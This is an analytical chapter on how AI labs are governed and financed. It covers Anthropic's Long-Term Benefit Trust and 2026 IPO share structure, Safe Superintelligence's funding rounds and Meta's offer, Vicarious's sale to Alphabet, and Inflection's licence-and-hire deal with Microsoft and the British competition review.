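Anthropic's founders wanted some of the power over the company to go to people who would not profit from it. When they closed their Series C round in 2023, they created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to the new Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company.

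Class T shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust was to choose one of the five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, they cannot stop the release of a model themselves. If they dislike what the company is doing, they can only replace the directors they elected.

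Critics doubted that shareholders would let them. Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. The essay also noted that some long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. That may be less alarming than it sounds, since the clause could just let those shareholders act if the trustees broke their own rules.

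The company's charter somewhat reassured the same critic. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post, concludes that Class T shares last until the trust decides to convert them, and that Anthropic cannot take away their powers before then. The charter also required five days' notice to the trust before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. The critic would have preferred a threshold of about 2 percent, because control of a company can shift through a series of small transfers.

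Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. This protects them from shareholders, but complacent trustees could keep appointing people like themselves.

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders could still overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees sided with them. If he is right, the trust is weakest in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when directors fired a popular chief executive and nearly all the staff took his side. Anthropic's employees held options and other share awards worth almost $250 billion at the listing price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The employees would have a lot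 to lose if the trust's directors did something that frightened investors.

Mowshowitz also considers the trust a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its appointments, which include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, give his view some support. Both know how to run a large company, and Narasimhan works in an industry that has to test dangerous products before selling them, but neither built his career on the risks of AI.

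### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June and a public version on 26 October. On 17 November it planned to sell 825 million shares, including shares from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range. A day later it set the price at $83 and the number of shares at 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

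It was the largest IPO in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had initially raised in the summer. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven companies, most of them suppliers, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

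Of the $26 billion, Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted against financing the two companies had already promised on certain conditions, so Anthropic got that money sooner but can draw less later. After fees, and excluding the founders' own share sales, Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the two offerings.

Existing holders sold 23,648,646 of the shares in the IPO. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million. Together, those sales account for the whole amount, so the early investors sold nothing in the offering itself.

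Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and most financial investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic investors | None on general matters | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
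| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three with their single share, even if every other shareholder votes against them. Two people familiar with the plan said in August that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

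The founders can keep this power after giving up nearly all their wealth in the company. They keep the 50.1 percent as long as they together hold at least 2 percent of the Class A shares they had at the listing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*. Each had about 239 million shares, so the minimum for the seven together is about 33 million, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the company. They have promised to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, though the promise is not legally binding. If they gave that much and sold nothing, they would still have ten times the minimum.

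Class N shares usually become Class A shares when a strategic investor sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. The founders' share always carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so these new votes would dilute those of other Class A shareholders but not the founders' majority.

### The risks in the prospectus

Anthropic tells buyers on the first page of the prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore lawfully choose a less profitable course. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors would pay less for the shares because of this duty. The rise in the offering price suggests that few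 were put off.

Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section of its S-1 is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The length of the filing's risk disclosures is weak evidence of caution, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing offers little to the public, who would bear many of the dangers without owning shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company.

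He highlights two passages about speed. In one, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. He read the other as saying that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. This is close to Altman's argument to Musk in 2015 that someone would build AGI anyway, and that it had better not be Google.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that just before trading began, winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes signed a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed it. People with such different aims probably had different reasons for signing, so the statement is better evidence that Anthropic had made many enemies than that it had any particular failing.

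### What the investors gained

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and fell to $88.91 on the second. At that price the company was worth about $1.16 trillion, or $1.6 trillion counting employees' options and similar rights.

Some of the largest gains went to investors who bought in years after Tallinn. In March 2025 the venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Notable Capital, which invested in that round, had made about 15 times its money by the listing 20 months later. By comparison, Founders Fund made at most 16 times its money on DeepMind, over more than three years.

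Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures each held about $25 billion of shares at the offering price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into about $7 billion. Iconiq had put in more than $6 billion since 2025 and held more than $26 billion. Amazon and Google did best, with shares together worth about $316 billion on 20 November. These gains are mostly on paper, and holders of such large stakes could not sell them all at once without lowering the price.

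Anthropic's spending commitments are a better explanation for why it went public than the funds' deadlines. It had promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that would fall due in the 12 months after the end of September. The deadlines do not explain the listing, because the company was only five years old and many of its venture investors had bought their shares in the previous two years.

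### Whether the listing made Anthropic more independent

Individual backers now have less power over Anthropic than they had over earlier labs. Musk could endanger OpenAI in 2017 by withholding quarterly payments of $5 million, and DeepMind's series C round fell far short after one venture firm declined to lead it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and added $117 billion. More than 400 venture investors own shares, and none owns more than 5 percent.

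Anthropic is much less independent of its suppliers. The two sums would cover little more than a quarter of its commitments, so the rest must come from customers or more fundraising. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier. Customers will pay for the machines if it can keep that up; otherwise, the suppliers' contracts will matter more than anything the public shareholders do.

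Those shareholders cannot dismiss Amodei or elect a director against the founders' wishes, but they can sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of staff pay. Most staff must wait up to six months before they can sell all their shares, and the founders up to a year, so the people who decide how fast to develop AI will be watching the price for some time.

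Investors were already judging Anthropic on its quarterly results before it listed. Its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was more than 12 times the figure a year earlier and about 45 percent above the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called this growth disappointing, and traders on prediction markets cut their estimate of the company's value by about 4 percent. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Newsweek that Anthropic now had to grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

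Such expectations make it harder for Anthropic to be cautious, but they do not prevent it. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Shareholders who objected could not vote to stop him, and the company's legal form made it hard to argue that he had failed in his duty to them. A longer delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would be harder to sustain, because the employees who can help the founders overrule the trust would also be losing money.

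The listing gives outsiders better information. Anthropic must now publish its financial results every quarter and can face legal penalties for misleading investors about them. Its charter is also public, so anyone can check who elects the directors, whereas Google and DeepMind never published the agreement that was supposed to control AGI. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a dangerous laboratory result may not count until it threatens the business.

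## Safe Superintelligence: billions raised without a product

Ilya Sutskever wanted a lab that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, would have nothing to sell until its work was finished. He left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, a step beyond AGI.

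In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company said its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had that product, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Earlier labs had felt commercial pressure. Founders Fund's partners wanted to know what DeepMind would sell, and when OpenAI needed money for computing, it gave Microsoft exclusive rights. SSI is a good test of whether patient investors can protect a lab from such pressure, because it has raised billions of dollars and never had a customer. Its founders still planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

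### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, which led the round; Alphabet; Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, as reported | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), the company's notices page, lists the investors in its first round. They knew not to expect a product soon, since SSI's chief executive told Reuters at the time that there would probably be none for a few years. SSI's founders had described their investors as "aligned" with the company's goal, but *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* reports that one investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed California's AI safety bill. These investors may have agreed with Sutskever more about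 superintelligence than about how to make it safe, though opposing one bill does not make a firm careless about safety.

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the venture firm Greenoaks planned to invest $500 million in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at a valuation of more than $30 billion. The round came to $2 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, and that Alphabet's cloud business announced in the same week that it would sell SSI access to Alphabet's AI chips. SSI therefore had strategic investors within a year of its founding.

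The three rounds add up to $8 billion, although some reports give the total as $7 billion. If the first two valuations included the new money, investors bought 20 percent of SSI in 2024 and 6.25 percent in 2025. After dilution, they would together have owned a quarter of the company, and the founders and staff the rest. The first round's shares, which cost $1 billion, would have been worth $6 billion seven months later, although SSI had released nothing in that time. SSI has not published who owns its shares or how the votes are divided.

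### Why investors paid

Sutskever was the main attraction for investors. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hinton's group built in 2012, and later worked on AlphaGo, the GPT models and the research behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Reuters attributed the $32 billion valuation to his record of predicting the next big thing in AI, according to Neowin's *Nvidia and Google back Sutskever's quest for artificial superintelligence*. That record is good evidence that he can choose a promising line of research, but much weaker evidence that he can make a superintelligence safe, which nobody has done.

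Investors also hoped for a very large return. In one hypothetical case, SSI is worth $1.16 trillion ten years after they invest, as much as Anthropic was on its second day of trading, and two more funding rounds have each diluted their stakes by a quarter. A stake bought at the $32 billion valuation would then be worth about 20 times the original investment. If SSI is otherwise worth nothing and investors could earn 15 percent a year elsewhere, buying at that valuation is the better investment on average only if the chance of success is above roughly 20 percent. At the $5 billion valuation, a chance of about 3 percent would have been enough. Investors in 2025 therefore had to be far more confident of success than those in 2024, or expect a much larger payoff.

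Investors would not necessarily lose everything if SSI failed, because a larger company might buy it for its researchers. If all the investors hold the usual preferred shares, a sale for $3 billion would have repaid everyone who had invested by the end of 2025. SSI has about 50 employees, so that is $60 million per employee, roughly three to four times what Google paid per core researcher at DeepMind. Since Nvidia's investment, repaying everyone would take $8 billion, or $160 million per employee. Investors can recover money this way only while the researchers stay, since another company could instead hire them one at a time and pay the shareholders nothing.

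### Meta's offer

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutskever said that Meta had offered to acquire SSI that year. He refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and left to join Meta. Sutskever said that Gross gained a lot of "near-term liquidity", meaning money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI went with him.

Gross's last day was 29 June 2025. Sutskever took over as chief executive, Levy became president, and on 3 July Safe Superintelligence published Sutskever's message to staff and investors. He wrote that Gross's time there had been "winding down", and that the company was flattered by possible buyers' interest but wanted to see its work through.

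Fundraising had worn Hassabis out by the time Google made its offer, whereas Sutskever had just raised $2 billion. As Sutskever had hoped, the money let him turn down a buyer without worrying about next year's salaries.

It is harder to judge how firmly Sutskever refused. Meta's price is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much he gave up. Investors who had just bought shares at a $32 billion valuation would probably have opposed a sale near that price anyway, while those from the first round could have made several times their money. SSI has not published any rule against selling. As far as anyone can tell, it stayed independent in 2025 because Sutskever chose not to sell, and he could decide differently next time.

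Patel suggested that a co-founder would have been unlikely to leave if SSI were making many breakthroughs. Sutskever attributed the departure to money. Both explanations are plausible, and one departure is not enough to show which is right. But it does illustrate a drawback of refusing to sell, which is that staff at a private company may have to wait years to turn their shares into cash, while competitors can offer them cash now.

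### Nvidia's investment

In his July 2025 message, Sutskever wrote, "We have the compute". Four months later he explained to Patel why $3 billion was enough. Other labs raise much more, he said, but they spend a lot of it on running models for customers, sales staff and research into product features. New ideas can also be tested with little computing power at first. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and the experiments behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, needed no more than 64. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that OpenAI had to divide its computing power among many more projects.

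He did concede that more computing power helps a lab build the best possible system, as opposed to proving that an idea works. By July 2026 SSI wanted to build such a system. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported SSI's announcement that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and that its research was now "worth scaling". Neither company gave the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told the Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman that it was $5 billion. Two people said that the companies had agreed on the deal within weeks.

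SSI also got access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. In return, Nvidia received shares, SSI's help in developing Nvidia's present and future platforms, and access to SSI's research. According to the joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), Nvidia entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research".

Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) calls Nvidia's $5 billion investment in SSI something of a public validation for the company. Nvidia has probably learned more about SSI's research than any journalist has, so its decision to invest is some evidence that the research is promising. But Semafor points out that Nvidia may have been paying for a customer. Much of the money will return to Nvidia as chip purchases, and if SSI fails, another company will want to use the hardware. Nvidia can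 therefore benefit from the deal even if it thinks SSI is unlikely to succeed. The same investment from a venture fund would have been stronger evidence about the research.

Nvidia also had more reason to check that the research would need many chips than to check that it was safe. The announcement describes SSI's aim as a "robustly aligned" AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, but gives no findings about whether the company is getting closer to it.

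### How much insulation remains

SSI still has no revenue to protect and no users who might move to a rival. It has stayed silent for more than two years, which few companies that depended on sales could have done.

SSI is less insulated from the cost of computing. All the money it has raised would have covered about 13 months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the 2025 rate. SSI had enough money to be patient while Sutskever was testing ideas on a small scale. If the larger experiments succeed, he will probably need a bigger sum, most likely from suppliers such as Nvidia or from paying customers. Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic and was considering a deal with OpenAI when it invested in SSI, so SSI, which keeps its research secret from competitors, now relies on the discretion of a company that supplies them.

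Time may also become a problem. In the interview, Sutskever expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. A venture fund that started in 2024 would nominally have to repay its backers by 2034, perhaps before SSI had a product.

Some of SSI's current investors may already be impatient. In the summer of 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model in August. On 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put the launch within days and reported an estimate that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Globes did not name a source for that estimate, and SSI had announced nothing.

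SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The forecasting company's estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything by the end of the year had fallen from 38 percent in August to 3 percent. Baker may have been wrong about the plan, or the model may not have been ready. If investors did press for a launch, the lack of one so far is modest evidence that Sutskever can resist them.

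### A change of mind about gradual release

Sutskever had already begun to doubt the original plan by November 2025. He answered "Maybe" when Patel asked him that month whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first.

He still saw the attraction of the plan, because a company that competes in the market has to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, whereas an insulated one can wait until it is ready. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work. He now placed more importance on releasing AI in stages and in advance, because people, including most of those who build it, find future systems very hard to imagine, and seeing what AI can do persuades them much more than reading an essay about what it will do.

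Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found faults and corrected them. A lab that releases nothing avoids market pressure, but it also misses these corrections. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. But a first release that was already superintelligent would give the public little time to learn from weaker systems.

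The timing gives little support to the idea that commercial pressure caused the change, although releasing models would also bring in revenue. Sutskever spoke eight months before Nvidia's $5 billion investment, when he had recently refused to sell the company and said he had enough computing for his research. His argument also concerned safety, and other labs had made it for years. He warned that his new view might affect SSI's plans, but SSI has not announced a new plan.

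### What SSI has published about safety

SSI describes its method in one paragraph of its founding statement. The company treats safety and capabilities together, as technical problems to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and intends to keep safety ahead. The statement does not specify how far ahead safety should be or how to measure that lead.

Sutskever told Patel he thinks today's models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they cope badly with situations unlike those they trained on. He suspects this also makes alignment hard, since a model that has learned human values unreliably may drop them in a new situation. A method that made models generalise as well as people might therefore make them more capable and safer. When Patel asked what the method was, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Competition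 with other labs evidently limits what he will say, even though SSI has no product to protect.

Sutskever also proposed building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others the same way it understands itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might give humans little weight. Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best goal. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but did not know how to impose one.

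These are ideas about what a safe system might be like, and outsiders have no experiments to test them with. Sutskever imagines something like a gifted 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job after release. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change such a model's nature in unexpected ways. Tests before release could then miss problems that appeared only later, so SSI would need some way to keep checking the system while people used it. It has not published one, and it has not said what tests a system must pass before release or who outside the company would review the results.

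## Vicarious and Inflection: two labs absorbed by larger companies

Sutskever could turn Meta down because he had money and wanted to stay independent. Rich backers of AGI research also financed Vicarious, which ended up inside Alphabet after 12 years, and Inflection, which ended up inside Microsoft after two.

### Vicarious: from a model of the brain to warehouse robots

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010, the year DeepMind began. George had helped start Numenta, another company that modelled its software on the brain, and Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm. They wanted to build a computer version of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, language and movement.

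Founders Fund led Vicarious's first institutional round, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012). Vicarious later raised larger rounds.

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | $15 million | Good Ventures, which led the round; Founders Fund |
| March 2014 | $40 million | Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, the actor Ashton Kutcher |
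| November 2014 | $12 million | ABB, a maker of industrial robots |
| 2017 | $50 million | Khosla Ventures, which led the round |

Vicarious (2012) announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's investment firm, had promised to donate all its earnings to his foundation. Moskovitz also joined Vicarious's board, which gave him more formal power than he later had as a non-voting observer at Anthropic. Robohub's *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (2014) also lists Jeff Bezos among the investors but gives no amount.

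The founders seem to have pitched investors a general goal more than a timeline. According to VentureBeat, Phoenix said they told investors that people were doing "a lot of things that computers should be able to do", a remark that gives no date. Live Science's *Facebook, SpaceX CEOs Invest in Artificial Intelligence Company* warned that a computer that thinks like a person could be decades away, well beyond the life of a venture fund.

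Vicarious gradually turned to robots. ABB invested in November 2014 because it wanted help with machine learning and with robots that work alongside people. Two months later, *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) described the founders' hope that machines running their software would take over jobs such as cleaning. By 2017 Vicarious was calling its goal "artificial general intelligence for robots". It argued that robots had been dexterous enough for many tasks for over a decade, and that expensive hand-written software was holding them back.

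Robots gave Vicarious something to sell and suited its original aim, since a machine that handles unfamiliar objects needs some general intelligence. But the final product was much narrower. According to DCVC, a venture firm that had invested in 2014, the company rented out robots to stack pallets and to pick and pack goods in warehouses. It is unclear whether investors pushed for this change or the founders chose it.

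In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robot software company, bought Vicarious. Phoenix joined Intrinsic with a team of engineers and business staff, while George took a smaller group of researchers to DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. Founders Fund had backed both Vicarious and DeepMind early on.

The companies did not disclose the price. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) puts the money Vicarious raised at $250 million, so the investors as a group lost money if they received less than that. If they held the usual preferred shares, a price below $250 million could have left the founders and staff with little or nothing for their common shares. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence of a low price, because even a price several times higher would have been small for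 a company of Alphabet's size.

Founders Fund had held its first shares for about ten years by then, so the end of a fund's life may have encouraged the sale, though nobody involved has given that as a reason. Vicarious failed as an independent attempt at AGI, but George could continue his research at a lab with far more computing power. The warehouse business became part of Google itself in 2026, when Intrinsic moved there from Alphabet's group of experimental companies, according to The American Bazaar.

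### Inflection's first two years

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, who became chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, who had once pledged $1 billion to make DeepMind independent of Google. In 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt.

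Inflection trained its own language models and used them in Pi, a free chatbot it released in May 2023. It intended Pi to be a companion and promoted the chatbot's emotional intelligence as much as its knowledge. Inflection also worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world.

Few people used Pi. In February 2024 it ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits, and its share was not growing, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing Inflection's models because Pi had so few users.

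NAAG, an association of American state attorneys general, describes Inflection differently. In a September 2026 article on such deals, it says people saw Inflection as a formidable early entrant, not a struggling startup. The CMA had better evidence because it had the company's internal documents. Microsoft had a reason to make Inflection look weak, since that made approval easier, but Inflection's web traffic was low regardless of what Microsoft argued, and many of its competitors barely knew the company.

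### The deal with Microsoft

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, and Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March. It hired almost all of Inflection's team, with Suleyman becoming chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a larger company hires a startup's leaders and staff and pays to license its technology without buying the company.

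Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence, according to a Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick (2024). The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell its models to others. Microsoft paid about $30 million more for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA's published decision omits these sums but describes two further agreements. Microsoft extended Inflection's credit line and removed restrictions on its use. It also agreed to lend back some of the people it had just hired, to help their replacements run Inflection's systems.

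Inflection had about 70 employees, so $650 million came to roughly $9 million per employee, not counting whatever Microsoft paid them to move. Google had paid roughly twice as much per core researcher at DeepMind, but Inflection's 70 included support staff.

Inflection's investors would make a small profit, receiving $1.10 or $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that the venture firm Greylock, the investment firm Dragoneer and some others got the higher rate. Over two years, that is a respectable return of about 22 percent a year, but the total is far below the usual venture target. Investors who got the lower rate and had bought their shares in 2023 made 10 percent in less than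 a year.

Repaying $1.3 billion at $1.10 per dollar would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, and Inflection planned to cover the rest with its own cash. If the whole $1.3 billion had arrived as cash, Inflection must still have had at least $780 million in March 2024. Some of it may have come as computing credits, which would lower the figure. Inflection was also asking CoreWeave for a partial refund on computing it no longer needed.

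Inflection therefore does not seem to have been about to run out of money. According to evidence the CMA received, its team wanted to keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's resources. DeepMind had been in a similar position before its sale.

### Hoffman's three positions

Hoffman co-founded Inflection and sat on its board. He was also a director of Microsoft and a partner at Greylock, one of the investors that received $1.50 for each dollar they had put in.

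A Microsoft director should want Microsoft to pay as little as possible, while an Inflection director should want the opposite. A Greylock partner may instead prefer quick repayment to a long, risky attempt to make Inflection succeed. Microsoft also had conflicting interests, since it already owned shares in Inflection and had lent it money.

A director in Hoffman's position would normally disclose the conflict and leave the decision to others. It is unclear whether he abstained on either board. He promised in a LinkedIn post that all of Inflection's investors would do well out of the deal, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. The reported payments are consistent with that promise if a 10 percent profit counts as doing well. They do not show that Microsoft paid a fair price, because Inflection held no public auction and no other bidder has said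 what it would have offered.

### What became of the plans and promises

Inflection, like Anthropic, was a public benefit corporation, but the duty to weigh a public purpose applied to the company rather than its employees. After March 2024, the duty applied to a small firm with a new chief executive, Sean White, while the people who could build advanced models worked for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation. If Microsoft had bought Inflection, it would at least have owned a company with that duty, although an owner can usually change a subsidiary's charter.

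Inflection had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, including testing models before release. Microsoft had made the same commitments on the same day, so they still applied to Suleyman's team after the move.

Suleyman had helped negotiate safety conditions when Google bought DeepMind. The CMA lists no such conditions among the main parts of his deal with Microsoft, though it left many terms out of the published version. He had less to bargain with than in 2014, when Facebook also wanted DeepMind. He may also have felt less need for such conditions, because he was going to run Microsoft's consumer AI himself.

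According to the CMA, the former Inflection staff continued at least their consumer AI work at Microsoft, where they developed its chatbot, Copilot. Inflection kept Pi but turned to selling AI to businesses, which it had only begun to explore before the deal. In August 2024 it announced a way for users to export their conversations and a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power.

Even less is known about Vicarious. The "FPC" in its full name, Vicarious FPC, stands for flexible purpose corporation, a Californian legal form that lets directors pursue a stated aim besides profit. It is unclear what aim Vicarious chose, whether it had any safety rules, and whether Alphabet kept them.

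Inflection's deal was a success for Suleyman and Simonyan, who got senior jobs and much more computing power. Microsoft got a working team within weeks. The deal was closer to a rescue for the investors, who recovered their money from a company whose product had not caught on. Inflection lost nearly everyone who had built its technology, and its users were left with a chatbot that was no longer the company's priority.

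### Why buyers license and hire

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the US competition authorities and wait before completing them. A company that hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence may not have acquired anything it must report. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, notes that big technology companies often get scarce AI talent this way without a formal merger review. Avoiding the review saves time, which matters when rivals may be making offers to the same researchers.

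Companies can have reasons besides avoiding review to use this kind of deal. Microsoft told the CMA it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. An outright purchase would have included all of these, along with any debts and legal disputes Inflection had. Microsoft also said it needed the licence so its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

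When a startup is sold, the buyer pays the shareholders directly, and the terms of their preferred shares determine how the money is divided. In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company pays the startup, whose directors decide how much to pass on to shareholders. The shareholders keep their shares, but the startup has lost most of what made it valuable.

### The British decision

Microsoft argued that it had not merged with Inflection. It said Inflection's employees had resigned individually, no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned its technology and controlled Pi. In its view, it had only competed for staff, as any employer may.

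British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team brought shared knowledge, established projects and habits of working together, and could continue its work at once. AI products soon become outdated without the people who develop them, so the CMA concluded that a team with the right know-how may count as an enterprise even if the buyer gets nothing else.

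To review the deal, the CMA also had to find that the two businesses together supplied at least 25 percent of some product in Britain. Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5 percent of chatbot visits. The CMA reached a combined share of 60 to 70 percent by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft's 2019 investment let it influence OpenAI's policy. A buyer without a partner like OpenAI might have escaped review on this measure.

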